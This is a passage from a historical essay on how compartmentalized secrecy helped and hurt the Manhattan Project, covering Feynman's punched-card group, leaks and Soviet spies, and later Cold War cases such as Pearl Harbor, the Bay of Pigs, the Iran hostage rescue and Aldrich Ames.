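According to Archer, a major part of the speedup came from running up to three problems at once. At first the group sent a single deck of cards around the room, so the adding machine and the sorter sat idle while the cards were in the multiplier. The group then started a second problem, on cards of a different color, a few machines behind the first, and sometimes a third behind that. The colors kept the decks from getting mixed up.

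Running three decks at once reduced the machines' idle time, though no deck moved through them any faster. This could at most triple output, so it could explain most of the rise in the historians' figures but not a ninefold rise.

Christy needed one answer soon rather than many answers eventually, so the group changed its method and worked only on his problem. Errors then became the main obstacle. Harlow and Metropolis recalled that dust made the electrical contacts stick and caused at least one error in every third step. The group ignored errors in the last digits, but had to go back and repeat the work after a serious error.

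The operators noticed that an error spread slowly. Each new number depended only on the numbers near it, so a mistake on card 39 of a 50-card deck would reach only a few neighboring cards in the next cycle and a few more in the one after. They therefore took about ten cards from around the mistake and reran them from the point where it had happened, while the full deck kept going with the error still in it. When the small deck caught up, they replaced the bad cards with the corrected ones.

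This worked because ten cards go through a machine in about a fifth of the time fifty take. Suppose the operators found a mistake three cycles late. The small deck could run almost five cycles while the full deck ran one, so it would catch up before the full deck finished its next cycle. If the error spread by one card on each side per cycle, it would have reached about nine cards by then, and a ten-card deck would just cover it. With the old method, the group would have lost three full cycles.

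Feynman returned after three days away following his wife's death and found white, blue and yellow cards going around at once. He started to object that the operators were supposed to be doing only one problem. They told him to get out and wait for an explanation, and they finished the problem on time. They had worked out the repair method without him, so this episode is better evidence of their initiative than the total number of problems.

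### Other reasons for the speedup

Feynman said that all he had to do was tell the soldiers what the work was. But several other things changed at around the same time, including the management. By Feynman's own account, work had slowed because Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system, had stopped supervising it. Frankel had become fascinated by the machines and was using one to print mathematical tables that the laboratory already had. Lewis added that Frankel reportedly had trouble working with the soldiers.

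In January 1945, Frankel moved to another group and Feynman began to oversee the calculations. Output might have risen even if Feynman had told the soldiers nothing, because he was an attentive manager and they liked him. He also had help from Naomi Livesay, a mathematician who trained and supervised the operators and was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the machines.

The machines had also improved. The original multipliers could multiply only two numbers at a time and could not divide, so an operator had to match the card with another from a table of reciprocals and then multiply. In November 1944 the laboratory began using new machines that could multiply three numbers, and two of the machines could also divide. Harlow and Metropolis credited the rapid growth in output to these machines and to working in three shifts. They did not mention the lecture, although Metropolis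 had been the group's deputy leader. The new multipliers alone cannot explain why output rose in April, because they had already been running for at least four months when the group went through March without finishing a problem.

By then the operators, who had all started as beginners, had up to a year of practice. Archer wrote that the mathematician Richard Hamming arrived in April to help with programming, though Lewis put Hamming's recruitment in late 1944. Everyone was also working toward the test in July.

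From the start, the laboratory had expected the machines to be fast. Fitzpatrick (1999), in *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, reported a 1943 estimate that one calculation would take three to four weeks by machine and six to eight months by hand. The estimate was for a different bomb design and type of calculation, so it is only a rough guide. But the machine estimate is close to the three weeks that Lewis reported, which suggests that some of the improvement came from a badly run group reaching the speed expected of it.

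The date of the lecture is uncertain too. Archer thought it was probably in April 1945, although he wrote March in a draft of his paper, and Fitzpatrick's account suggests 1944. Archer seems to have inferred the date partly from the output, since he placed the lecture after the month with no finished problems. If so, the rise in output just after the lecture is weak evidence that the lecture caused it. Monthly counts are also erratic when problems overlap, because a group can finish none in March and still have three nearly done.

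Whether running several decks at once is another rival explanation depends on who thought of it. The Department of Energy's *Computers* credits Feynman. Lewis credits the soldiers and says they did it after the lecture, while Feynman wrote that "we" figured it out. If Feynman introduced the method as a manager, it competes with the lecture as a cause. If the soldiers devised it because they now cared how soon the answers came out, it was one of the ways the lecture helped.

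The second possibility is plausible, even though workers could notice an idle machine without understanding the bomb. People who do not know what a job is for have little reason to suggest a faster way to do it, and they may not know which changes are safe. So it would be a mistake to credit the lecture only with the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of the colored decks.

### Motivation and usable information

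The lecture motivated the soldiers because they learned that their work mattered to the war. It also gave them information that let them do things they could not do before, such as judge whether a result made sense.

The difference matters for secrecy because an organization can often motivate people without revealing much. A manager can say that a job will help win the war without saying what it is for. Usable information has to be specific, and the same details may help a spy. Lewis described how staff at Columbia University, which ran calculations for Los Alamos in 1945, mailed the results without labels so that they would mean nothing to an outsider. Feynman's operators had understood just as little about the numbers they worked with.

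At Oak Ridge, telling the engineers more helped almost entirely because they could use the information. They were about to do something dangerous because they did not know about slow neutrons. Feynman never suggested that they were not trying hard enough, and more enthusiasm would not have helped.

The Los Alamos case mixes the effects of motivation and information. The extra hours look like the result of motivation. The repair decks depended more on information, since the operators had to see how far a mistake could travel in each cycle. But someone could have taught them how the calculation fitted together without telling them it was for a bomb. Feynman explained the war work and the numbers together, so his story separates the two effects less clearly than controlled experiments on telling workers the purpose.

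The hand-computing group, which grew to 25 people using desk calculators, is not a proper control group for the soldiers. According to Lewis, nobody gave this group a similar explanation, but some members may have known or guessed the purpose anyway, since many of the first were scientists' wives. Lewis also did not report how the group's output changed over time.

The hand-computing group shows that narrow tasks need not be slow. Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues used the group to test the procedure. One person only multiplied, another only added, and each passed the result along on a card. This was much faster than having each person do every step, and it matched the predicted speed of the machines. When the machines came, Feynman organized a race against them, and the group kept up for about two days before it tired. The race motivated people without revealing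 anything about the bomb.

The hand-computing group also had a good coordinator. Mary Frankel, Stanley Frankel's wife, broke each calculation into parts, wrote the instructions and told people how many digits to use. For the more important calculations, the group did the work twice and a supervisor checked it along the way. People doing small parts of a calculation can manage with little context if someone who understands the whole prepares the work well and checks for mistakes. The soldiers had much less of this help while Stanley Frankel was neglecting their group.

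### The calutron race

The best-known story on the other side comes from Oak Ridge, where the Y-12 plant used magnets in machines called calutrons to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The company that ran the plant hired young local women, many just out of high school, to watch meters and turn knobs to keep the readings within set limits. The women did not know what the machines were for.

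Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the project's daily business under Groves, told the story in his memoir, *The Road to Trinity* (1987). He had noticed from the production figures that these operators were doing better than Ernest Lawrence's scientists, even though Lawrence was the physicist who had developed the calutron. He told Lawrence, and they agreed to a race, which Lawrence's scientists lost. Nichols thought the women won because they followed their training without asking for reasons, while the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of a dial.

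This supports Groves's belief that curiosity can distract people from their work. But Nichols was comparing two groups with very different training and habits, so the race cannot show whether the same women would have done worse if they had known the purpose. Nichols was also one of the two competitors, and he told the story more than forty years after his side won.

The task suited people who knew little about it because a meter showed the operators when something was wrong, they knew which knob to turn, and they could soon see whether it had worked. The punched-card operators had no such meter, and a wrong number on a card could look just like a right one. The people wheeling uranium solution through the plant also had no meter to warn them that they were close to a chain reaction.

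The race also measured only how much uranium each group produced during the contest. A scientist who stopped to find out why a needle was moving produced less that day, but might have found a fault affecting every calutron in the building.

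## What leaked from the Manhattan Project despite its compartments

The Army accepted delays at Los Alamos and a serious danger at Oak Ridge in return for secrecy. It kept the bomb fairly secret from Germany, Japan and the American public, but not from the Soviet Union.

### The leak investigations

According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, Groves commissioned an official history of the project in late 1944. Its security volume counts more than 1,500 investigations since September 1943 into "loose talk" and other leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reported that most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. The volume also records more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan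 Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) called those 100 cases confirmed, but the volume lists them only as suspected.

Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes several of the investigations. In 1944 a man taking secret engineering papers to Oak Ridge lost them at Penn Station in New York while phoning his wife. A security agent found them at the information booth. An Oak Ridge secretary wrote to her uncle that "the product" would soon end the war, then dropped the letter on a bus. Investigators also traced several ministers' sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless religious pamphlet.

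Compartments could limit the damage from the lost papers, which covered only part of the project. They offered less protection against the secretary, who had learned a good deal by handling confidential work for other people. They offered no protection against a naval lieutenant who told a dinner party in March 1945 that about ten pounds of uranium-235 would end the war. He had heard a lecture at Harvard in 1942, read technical magazines and guessed the rest from the common knowledge that Tennessee had a large secret project.

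The figure of 1,500 is the number of investigations, not lost secrets. It includes false alarms, and it would have been higher if the Army had employed more investigators. It also omits leaks that nobody noticed, including the most serious ones.

### Germany, Japan and the American public

Project leaders expected German spies but found no evidence of any, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) also concluded that German and Japanese spying seems to have accomplished little, though he warned that information about it is hard to get. If he is right, neither country seriously tested the compartments.

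In March 1944 the Cleveland Press published an article by John Raper, a columnist who had been on vacation in New Mexico. It named Los Alamos, identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge and mentioned reports of huge explosions. The historian Alex Wellerstein reprinted the article in full and, in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013), considered it the worst press leak of the war because it gave a spy so many reasons to look further. One reason was the secrecy itself. Raper had heard that mechanics at Los Alamos had to hand each piece of work to someone else before finishing it, which suggested that the place was important.

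The Army failed to hide the laboratory's existence but hid its purpose fairly well. Some of Raper's informants thought it was making poison gas, and others had heard of a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

Groves stopped other publications from following up the story. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wellerstein found no sign that Germany or Japan used the article, and he thought the project had been lucky. Some word of the bomb may have reached Germany anyway. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes a rumor about the bomb that the physicist Werner Heisenberg remembered hearing, and a related leak in a German science journal in August 1944.

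At home, the government relied on voluntary press censorship. In 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other elements. Because the request went to thousands of newspapers, many editors learned from it that the subject was sensitive. Flying Cars and Food Pills, a history website, reports that project staff still listed 77 violations in September 1944.

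Compartments also helped keep the secret, because most workers never knew what their work would produce, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Media Censorship*. The secret was weaker in Washington. The History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts the censorship director's boast of the "best-kept single secret of the war" with Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret there.

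### Congress

Congress knew the project existed because it was paying for it. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote that the money came from general funds for Army engineering and war production, and that officials told a few members about the project in closed sessions "in a general way". In February 1945, he told one subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and declined to answer several other questions.

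The project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents, including rumors of great waste. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the site in Washington State. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on a committee that approved the Army's spending, now threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, roads and housing. He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives to tour the main sites.

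The secret held in Congress mainly because its leaders cooperated. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, they hid the money in larger spending bills and told other members not to ask. This kept the project's purpose from nearly everyone whose job was to check how the Army spent public money. Engel's questions about roads and housing had little to do with bomb design, and Patterson's proposal suggests that the department could have answered many of them safely.

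### What Soviet spies could see

Soviet intelligence had a source on bomb research before Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. According to Ord, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister who saw top-secret files, sent Moscow a summary of the British research in September 1941. Pruitt, in an article for History.com, profiles another British spy, Melita Norwood, who was secretary to a director of Britain's bomb program. Like the Oak Ridge secretary, both learned secrets by working for someone with wide access. Limiting the number of coordinators does not help much if the limit leaves out their assistants.

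During the war, investigators found Soviet informants at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories by watching suspects, and the laboratories dismissed the informants. One man dismissed from Chicago was an Army reserve officer. The Army then posted him to northern Canada, and agents found highly classified papers in his baggage.

Wellerstein (2015) observed in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces read mail and listened to telephone calls but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. Three of the four best-known spies in the American project worked there.

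| Spy | Job | What the job let him see |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in New York, then at Los Alamos | Theory of uranium separation, then calculations for the plutonium bomb |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Experiments on implosion |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Parts for the plutonium bomb's explosives |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety officer at Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Work in many buildings, including the production of polonium |

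Fuchs, a German-born communist, came to the United States with the British team. He first worked in New York on the theory of separating uranium by gaseous diffusion. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a Soviet report from January 1944 that praised the calculations he had already delivered. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he studied implosion and estimated the energy the bomb would release. The move left him with important knowledge of both making the material and designing the weapon, which the project had tried to keep apart.

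Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also attended a high-level conference on the hydrogen bomb after the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and passed on some early ideas for that weapon. The free discussion at Los Alamos probably helped him understand what other groups were doing. But much of his most valuable information concerned implosion, which was his own area of work. He would have needed that information even under Groves's strictest rules, so Oppenheimer's more open rules were not to blame for the whole loss.

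Hall was 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He also worked on implosion, and he gave Moscow a second account of it, independent of Fuchs's. As a scientist he could join the laboratory's technical discussions, so its internal rules did little to limit him. The Soviets could compare the two men's reports even if neither man knew about the other.

Greenglass had much less access. He was an Army sergeant in the Special Engineer Detachment, the same unit as Feynman's punched-card operators, and his shop made parts for the bomb's explosives. Ord lists Greenglass's main contribution as information on the explosive lenses, which shaped the blast to squeeze the plutonium evenly, and the initiator, which released neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction.

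Greenglass later drew the bomb for the 1951 trial of his sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg. Wellerstein (2014), in *The riddle of Julius Rosenberg*, recounts a dispute about how much the drawing revealed. The physicist Philip Morrison called it crude and of little value to the Soviets, but a judge concluded that it showed the basic principle of implosion. Both could be right, since a rough sketch may reveal an idea without showing how to make it work. Wellerstein adds that Greenglass's information at least helped confirm what other spies had reported.

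Compartments seem to have limited what Greenglass could pass on. He could describe pieces of the bomb, while Fuchs could explain the calculations behind it. But Greenglass was a machinist without Fuchs's training and might not have understood the calculations even if he had seen them, so compartments may explain only part of the difference between what the two men leaked.

Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family and came back as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The Army drafted him and put him to work on radiation safety. At Dayton, the project prepared polonium for the bomb's initiator. Russian accounts credit Koval with passing on information about the initiator, but historians know less about what he delivered than about what Fuchs did. His job was a weak point in the compartments because a safety officer has to enter many workshops and know what is dangerous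 in each. The Army could not have just abolished such jobs, because Oak Ridge had nearly suffered a disaster when too few people knew about the dangers.

The Soviets compartmentalized their own network too. Fuchs and Greenglass passed material to the same courier, Harry Gold. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Espionage*, his arrest led to the arrests of Gold and Greenglass. Hall used a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him. The FBI had evidence against Hall from decrypted Soviet messages but did not want to reveal it in court, and he was never charged.

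### How much time the Soviets saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years after the first American test. Ord reports a common estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimated two years, mainly because spies told the Soviets in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. Rhodes thought they would otherwise have learned this in August 1945.

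In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes instead emphasized that the Soviets learned what had worked and what had not, which spared them from repeating the Americans' failed approaches. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the Los Alamos design.

Wellerstein was more cautious about estimating how much the stolen information saved the Soviets. They did not fully trust it and repeated the work themselves. Most of the effort of building a bomb also goes into making the uranium or plutonium, and although spies helped somewhat with this, Soviet engineers had to work out most of it themselves.

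Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, gives another reason to doubt that getting knowledge earlier brought the Soviet bomb forward by the same amount of time. He found that a shortage of uranium and a badly damaged industry slowed the Soviets most. Groves had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The head of the Soviet program said that uranium captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If the program was waiting for uranium, solving a physics problem six months sooner might not have brought the test forward at all.

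American forecasts provide a rough check on how much time espionage saved the Soviets, because they did not explicitly allow for it. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected a Soviet bomb in about five years, or around 1951. The Soviets tested one about two years before that, which matches the higher estimate of the spies' contribution. But Gordin attributed the speed largely to Stalin, who forced a poor country to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. The forecasts had not allowed for that either, so the two-year gap cannot be credited to espionage alone.

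Some useful information came from an official publication rather than from spies. The first edition of Smyth's official account contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of the chain reaction absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. The government deleted the sentence from the second edition. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two editions line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

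Wellerstein pointed out that Groves and other well-informed generals wanted to make the bomb slower and more expensive for the Soviets to build, and did not expect to keep it from them forever. If the leaks saved the Soviets an estimated one to two years, better protection might have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

### The spies nobody can count

It is much harder to say how many years the compartments gained. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a claim in the project's official history that quick action had kept spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information. The claim was badly wrong because the history's writers knew only about the spies the Army had caught.

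The list of known spies is probably still incomplete. Some 70 years after the war, Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified Oscar Seborer as a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, according to a news report reproduced in RallyPoint's *Historians Find Another Spy in the U.S. Atomic Bomb Project*. Historians have also argued for years about whether another spy, code-named Perseus, existed.

Even a complete list of leaks would give a distorted picture of how well the compartments worked. Someone who turned knobs at Oak Ridge without knowing why had little to offer a Soviet agent, who might never have approached them or might have given up after a useless report. Spies with better access were more likely to leave traces in Soviet files, intercepted messages and confessions. Historians therefore know most about the people the compartments failed to stop, and can't count how many others had nothing useful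 to pass on. Soviet records of such recruits would be the closest thing to direct evidence that the compartments worked.

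## Compartments in Cold War intelligence and military operations, 1947 to 2000

In December 1945, Szilard told one congressional committee that secrecy had delayed the bomb, while another committee investigated how Japan had surprised the American fleet at Pearl Harbor four years earlier. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year before the attack. The investigation helped persuade Congress to create the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 to put such evidence together in one central office. The agency also had to protect secrets, which often conflicted with its duty to combine evidence.

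### Pearl Harbor

The decoded messages went to President Roosevelt, a few cabinet members and a small group of senior officers. Couriers carried them around Washington in locked pouches, waited while each man read, and took them back. Readers therefore had no file for comparing one message with the next. Nobody had the job of combining the messages with everything else the government knew about Japan.

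The commanders in Hawaii were not on the distribution list for decoded Japanese messages. On September 24, 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. The Army had translated the message by October 9, but nobody in Washington sent it to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor.

Keeping the list short made sense because Japan would probably have changed its codes if it had learned that Americans were reading its messages. Six months after Pearl Harbor, codebreakers working on a Japanese naval code warned the Navy of the coming attack on Midway, and the Navy won the battle.

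The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of the failure to anticipate the attack in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). A review in a CIA journal quotes her point that "no single person or agency" ever had all the signals, her term for evidence of the coming attack, at one moment. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* lists decoded cables and ship movements as examples of signals, and describes the "noise" around them as a blizzard of conflicting or mistaken information.

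Much of the noise was plausible. According to the History News Network article *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target. Earlier false alarms had made people less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

Wohlstetter's argument supports only part of the case against secrecy. The strongest evidence for that case is the message about the five areas, because Kimmel had more reason than anyone to wonder why Tokyo wanted to know where each ship was moored. He later said that seeing the message would have changed his plans, though he had his reputation to defend. Officials in Washington were also reading Tokyo's requests for reports on ships at Manila, Panama and the Pacific coast, so the Honolulu request stood out less to them.

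But if Washington had sent Kimmel every message, he would have received the noise too. The government lacked a coordinator with access to most of the evidence and enough time to sort it. Sending the messages to more people would not have filled that role, which could have been filled without adding many readers. The 9/11 Commission later drew on Wohlstetter's work.

### How wartime secrecy became permanent

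The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which came out of Senator McMahon's committee, turned the Manhattan Project's secrecy into peacetime law. It created a category called Restricted Data, covering the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of their explosive material, and the use of that material to generate power. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government reads the law as covering even a bomb design that a private citizen works out at home.

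The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain started its own program and tested a bomb in 1952, repeating much of the work its wartime partner had already done. The new rules kept Britain out more effectively than they did the Soviet Union, which by then had long had the Los Alamos design from Fuchs.

The National Security Act of 1947 made the director of the CIA responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. Officials did this by compartmenting information according to how it was collected, such as by codebreaking, spy planes and later satellites. This made sense for protecting sources, since anyone who saw a satellite photograph could learn what the satellite could see. But it was awkward for analysts, who could rarely answer a question from one source. Someone counting Soviet missiles might need photographs, intercepted signals and reports from spies,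 and therefore access to several compartments.

The military used similar arrangements for weapons. A 1978 presidential order set rules for special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than normal classification does. One such program produced the F-117 stealth fighter, which first flew in 1981. Although the project was large, the Air Force did not admit that the plane existed until 1988.

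### The Bay of Pigs

On April 17, 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. According to a later CIA account, the agency's director, Allen Dulles, asked its inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, for an internal investigation.

The project began as a slow buildup of guerrillas inside Cuba, but by November 1960 it had become an invasion whose success depended on how the Cuban public would react. American intelligence estimated Castro's army at 32,000 men and his militia at 200,000. The planners hoped the exiles could hold a beachhead long enough to set off an uprising. Kirkpatrick (1961), in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, concluded that the CIA had no evidence that significant numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders, or that any organized resistance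 could lead them.

The planners already had most of the information behind this missing fact. The project's intelligence section sent them a copy of every report it processed. Kirkpatrick also thought that recent studies by the government's main estimating offices were a clear warning that the plan needed another look. But most of the people best placed to judge the plan were not shown it.

Security rules kept the chief of the intelligence section out of the project's war room. He had no clearance for photographic intelligence, and in the final weeks his staff could not read the cables from the planners' own agents. A separate unit of four officers under the invasion's military chief interpreted the evidence instead. They were so deeply involved in preparing the landing that Kirkpatrick did not expect them to be fully objective. He thought a senior analyst with no stake in the operation should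 have done the job.

Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, wrote in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that nobody told even Robert Amory, the head of the CIA's analysts, about the operation. Amory had taken part in amphibious landings during the Second World War. But in early 1961, as part of an attempt to get a high-level review, the planners briefed an admiral from the Office of National Estimates, which wrote the government's most authoritative forecasts.

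The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, also evaluated an earlier version of the plan favorably. They later said they had received the final version only orally, so their staffs could not study it in the normal way. They had also relied on the CIA's assurance that many insurgents would join the exiles at once. Their approval therefore added little independent support for that assumption, which was the one that most needed checking.

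Some of the isolation had little to do with security. The CIA's chief of operations for clandestine work twice heard that the project was being mismanaged and chose not to get involved. The agency's project review committee never examined it. Kirkpatrick put much of the blame on poor organization and on momentum. The exiles were restless, Guatemala wanted their training camp gone, and the rainy season was coming. Planners under such pressure might have ignored a skeptical analyst even if they had given one access to the plan.

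The planners also kept the invasion date from resistance groups inside Cuba and from the CIA's own base in Miami. Kirkpatrick remarked that the resistance could hardly have risen up on time even if it had numbered 100,000. This secrecy contradicted the whole idea of the plan, but it probably changed little because the organized resistance barely existed. Telling people inside Cuba would also have been risky, because Castro's security forces were good at catching agents.

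Secrecy was much more effective at keeping colleagues apart than at keeping outsiders ignorant. American newspapers had reported on the exiles' recruitment and training for more than three months. One radio operator inside Cuba knew about almost every paramilitary operation there, and at least six CIA employees were in contact with the same wealthy exile. The CIA still gave the invaders old B-26 bombers instead of better planes because it wanted to hide an American role that the newspapers had already described.

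According to the CIA's account, Kirkpatrick's conclusions angered senior officers in the branch that had run the invasion, and the branch wrote a rebuttal in January 1962. Jack Pfeiffer, an agency historian, later questioned Kirkpatrick's motives and fairness in a draft that became the CIA's *Bay of Pigs Volume V* (2016). Many participants blamed President Kennedy for canceling air strikes planned for the morning of the landing.

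In *Report on the Cuban Operation*, a memorandum to the CIA's next director, Kirkpatrick blamed the invasion's defeat mainly on the government's failure to recognize how large an operation it would take to overthrow Castro, rather than on compartments. He also thought the invasion might have been doomed from the start. If so, telling more analysts about the plan could not have won the battle, but it could have given Kennedy a better reason to call off the invasion.

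### The Iran hostage rescue

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. On April 24, 1980, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* on a mission to rescue them. The helicopters flew to Desert One, a refueling site in the Iranian desert almost 600 nautical miles away, and transport planes flew the rescue troops there separately. Commanders had decided they needed six working helicopters to continue from Desert One, but they had only five. President Carter agreed to call off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the transport planes, and eight men died.

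Admiral James Holloway led a group of six senior officers who reviewed the mission. None of them had known about it beforehand. Their findings covered 23 issues. For each one, they described what had happened, explained the planners' reasons, proposed an alternative and estimated how much it would have weakened security. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), the public version, preserves these findings almost intact.

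Secrecy mattered more in the Iran hostage rescue mission than at the Bay of Pigs, because the guards might have killed or moved the hostages if warned. A few people on the edges of the project guessed what was coming but kept quiet, and the mission stayed secret until the planes had left Iran. It is difficult to judge how much of the secrecy was necessary.

The helicopter crews lacked three facts that might have kept more of them flying.

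| Missing fact | Who held it | Why the crews did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds of suspended dust could occur along the route | The task force's weather team, which had a table of how often they occurred by place and month | Security rules kept the team and the pilots apart, and an intelligence officer carried weather information between them |
| The weather was clear at Desert One | The crew of the leading transport plane | The mission's strict limits on radio use |
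| In this type of helicopter, a certain rotor warning had never turned out to mean a cracked blade | Navy maintenance records | Nobody had researched the warning for the crews |

The dust is the clearest case of a compartment blocking information. The weather team had the data by December 1979 and put it in an annex to the plan, but the pilots said nobody had told them about it. The pilots could not question the forecasters, who never heard the pilots' concerns. Holloway's group thought a weather officer could have visited the pilots' training site without endangering the mission.

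Still, the group thought it unlikely that such contact would have changed the outcome that night. Even pilots who knew about dust in general would have had to fly through it, though they might have been better prepared or have turned back early enough to try again another day. The subject also might not have come up.

Knowing that the weather at Desert One was clear could have made more difference. One helicopter lost several instruments in the dust and turned back about 25 minutes from clear air. Its pilot said he would probably have continued if he had known what lay ahead, and his would have been the sixth working helicopter. The group concluded that someone could have sent him a secure message with little risk.

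This was a failure of secrecy but not of need-to-know, since the pilot was entitled to a weather report. The Americans could not talk to each other because they were keeping radio silence to prevent Iranians from listening. The mission might have failed even with a sixth helicopter, because the helicopters reached Desert One up to 85 minutes late and the rescuers were running out of darkness.

Knowing the third fact would also have been enough to provide a sixth helicopter. Its crew had landed in the desert after a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade and then abandoned it, as normal procedure required. This type of helicopter had never had a cracked blade in more than 38,000 flight hours. The warning had also appeared during training. Holloway's group suggested that the staff of an established squadron might have investigated it, but the task force had assembled its helicopter unit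 for the mission.

The planners considered having a small group of experienced outsiders criticize the plan but decided against it for security reasons, so they reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs did without their usual staff, and as far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody wrote down a complete final plan before the mission. Holloway's group thought the decision not to use outside critics affected almost every other issue, because a good critic might have raised many of them in time.

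Concern for secrecy pushed the planners to keep the helicopter force small, and maintenance data had persuaded them that eight were enough. Holloway's group thought that planners without that concern would have wanted at least ten, and that the *Nimitz* could have launched eleven. Five of the eight helicopters were fit to continue from Desert One. At the same rate, about seven of eleven would have been fit to continue.

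Secrecy also ruled out a full rehearsal. Ten days before the mission, two transport planes and four helicopters practiced refueling in the American desert. The real site was darker, dustier and much more crowded, with 28 engines running. Some pilots did not recognize the people giving them orders. A full rehearsal would probably have exposed this confusion, but it would not have saved the mission, which the commanders had called off before the collision.

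Holloway's group found it hard to criticize security measures that had succeeded, but it concluded that the planners could have safely adopted most of its proposals with a more precise security plan. It wanted them to keep a strict need-to-know rule but base it on "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". The planners would first have asked who could improve the mission, then looked for ways to limit the risk of telling those people.

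William Odom, an Army general on the White House's National Security Council staff, read the full classified version of the Holloway report. In *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, he said it was too hard on some of the security measures but agreed that secrecy had worsened most of the other major problems. He put more of the blame on rivalry between the military services and unclear lines of command. He also admitted that he had encouraged confidence in the mission after seeing too little of the preparations, and he had been left out of the final briefings.

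Secrecy contributed to the poor organization of Operation Eagle Claw, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. According to *Desert One*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the need for extreme secrecy prevented the mission's commander, General James Vaught, from using an existing military organization, and he had to assemble a staff from scattered units. Radvanyi's later military study, *Operation Eagle Claw*, also treats excessive secrecy as a cause of problems throughout the operation.

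### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

The strongest Cold War evidence for tighter compartments comes from the cases of two American insiders. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. That June he gave the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, the names of nearly all the important Soviet sources he knew about. The Soviet Union executed at least ten of the people he betrayed. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

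Ames knew so many names because he was in charge of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations. He checked its cases for signs that the KGB had discovered them. This made him a coordinator who had to compare many cases, so he met the need-to-know test for much of what he sold. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have stopped him. The CIA would have had to divide his job among several people or hide the sources' identities from the person reviewing their cases, which might have made a Soviet spy harder to find.

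After its sources began to disappear, the CIA moved new Soviet cases into a much smaller compartment in 1986. The new sources seemed to survive, but this is weak evidence that the smaller compartment protected them, because Ames left for a posting in Rome that July. Secrecy also hampered the search for the traitor. The CIA and the FBI did not set up a full joint investigation until 1991, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later criticized the CIA for not involving the FBI sooner.

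Enforcing need-to-know would have helped more in Ames's later years. By 1993 his job covered the drug trade, but FBI agents who searched his office that year found 144 secret documents, most of them unrelated to drugs.

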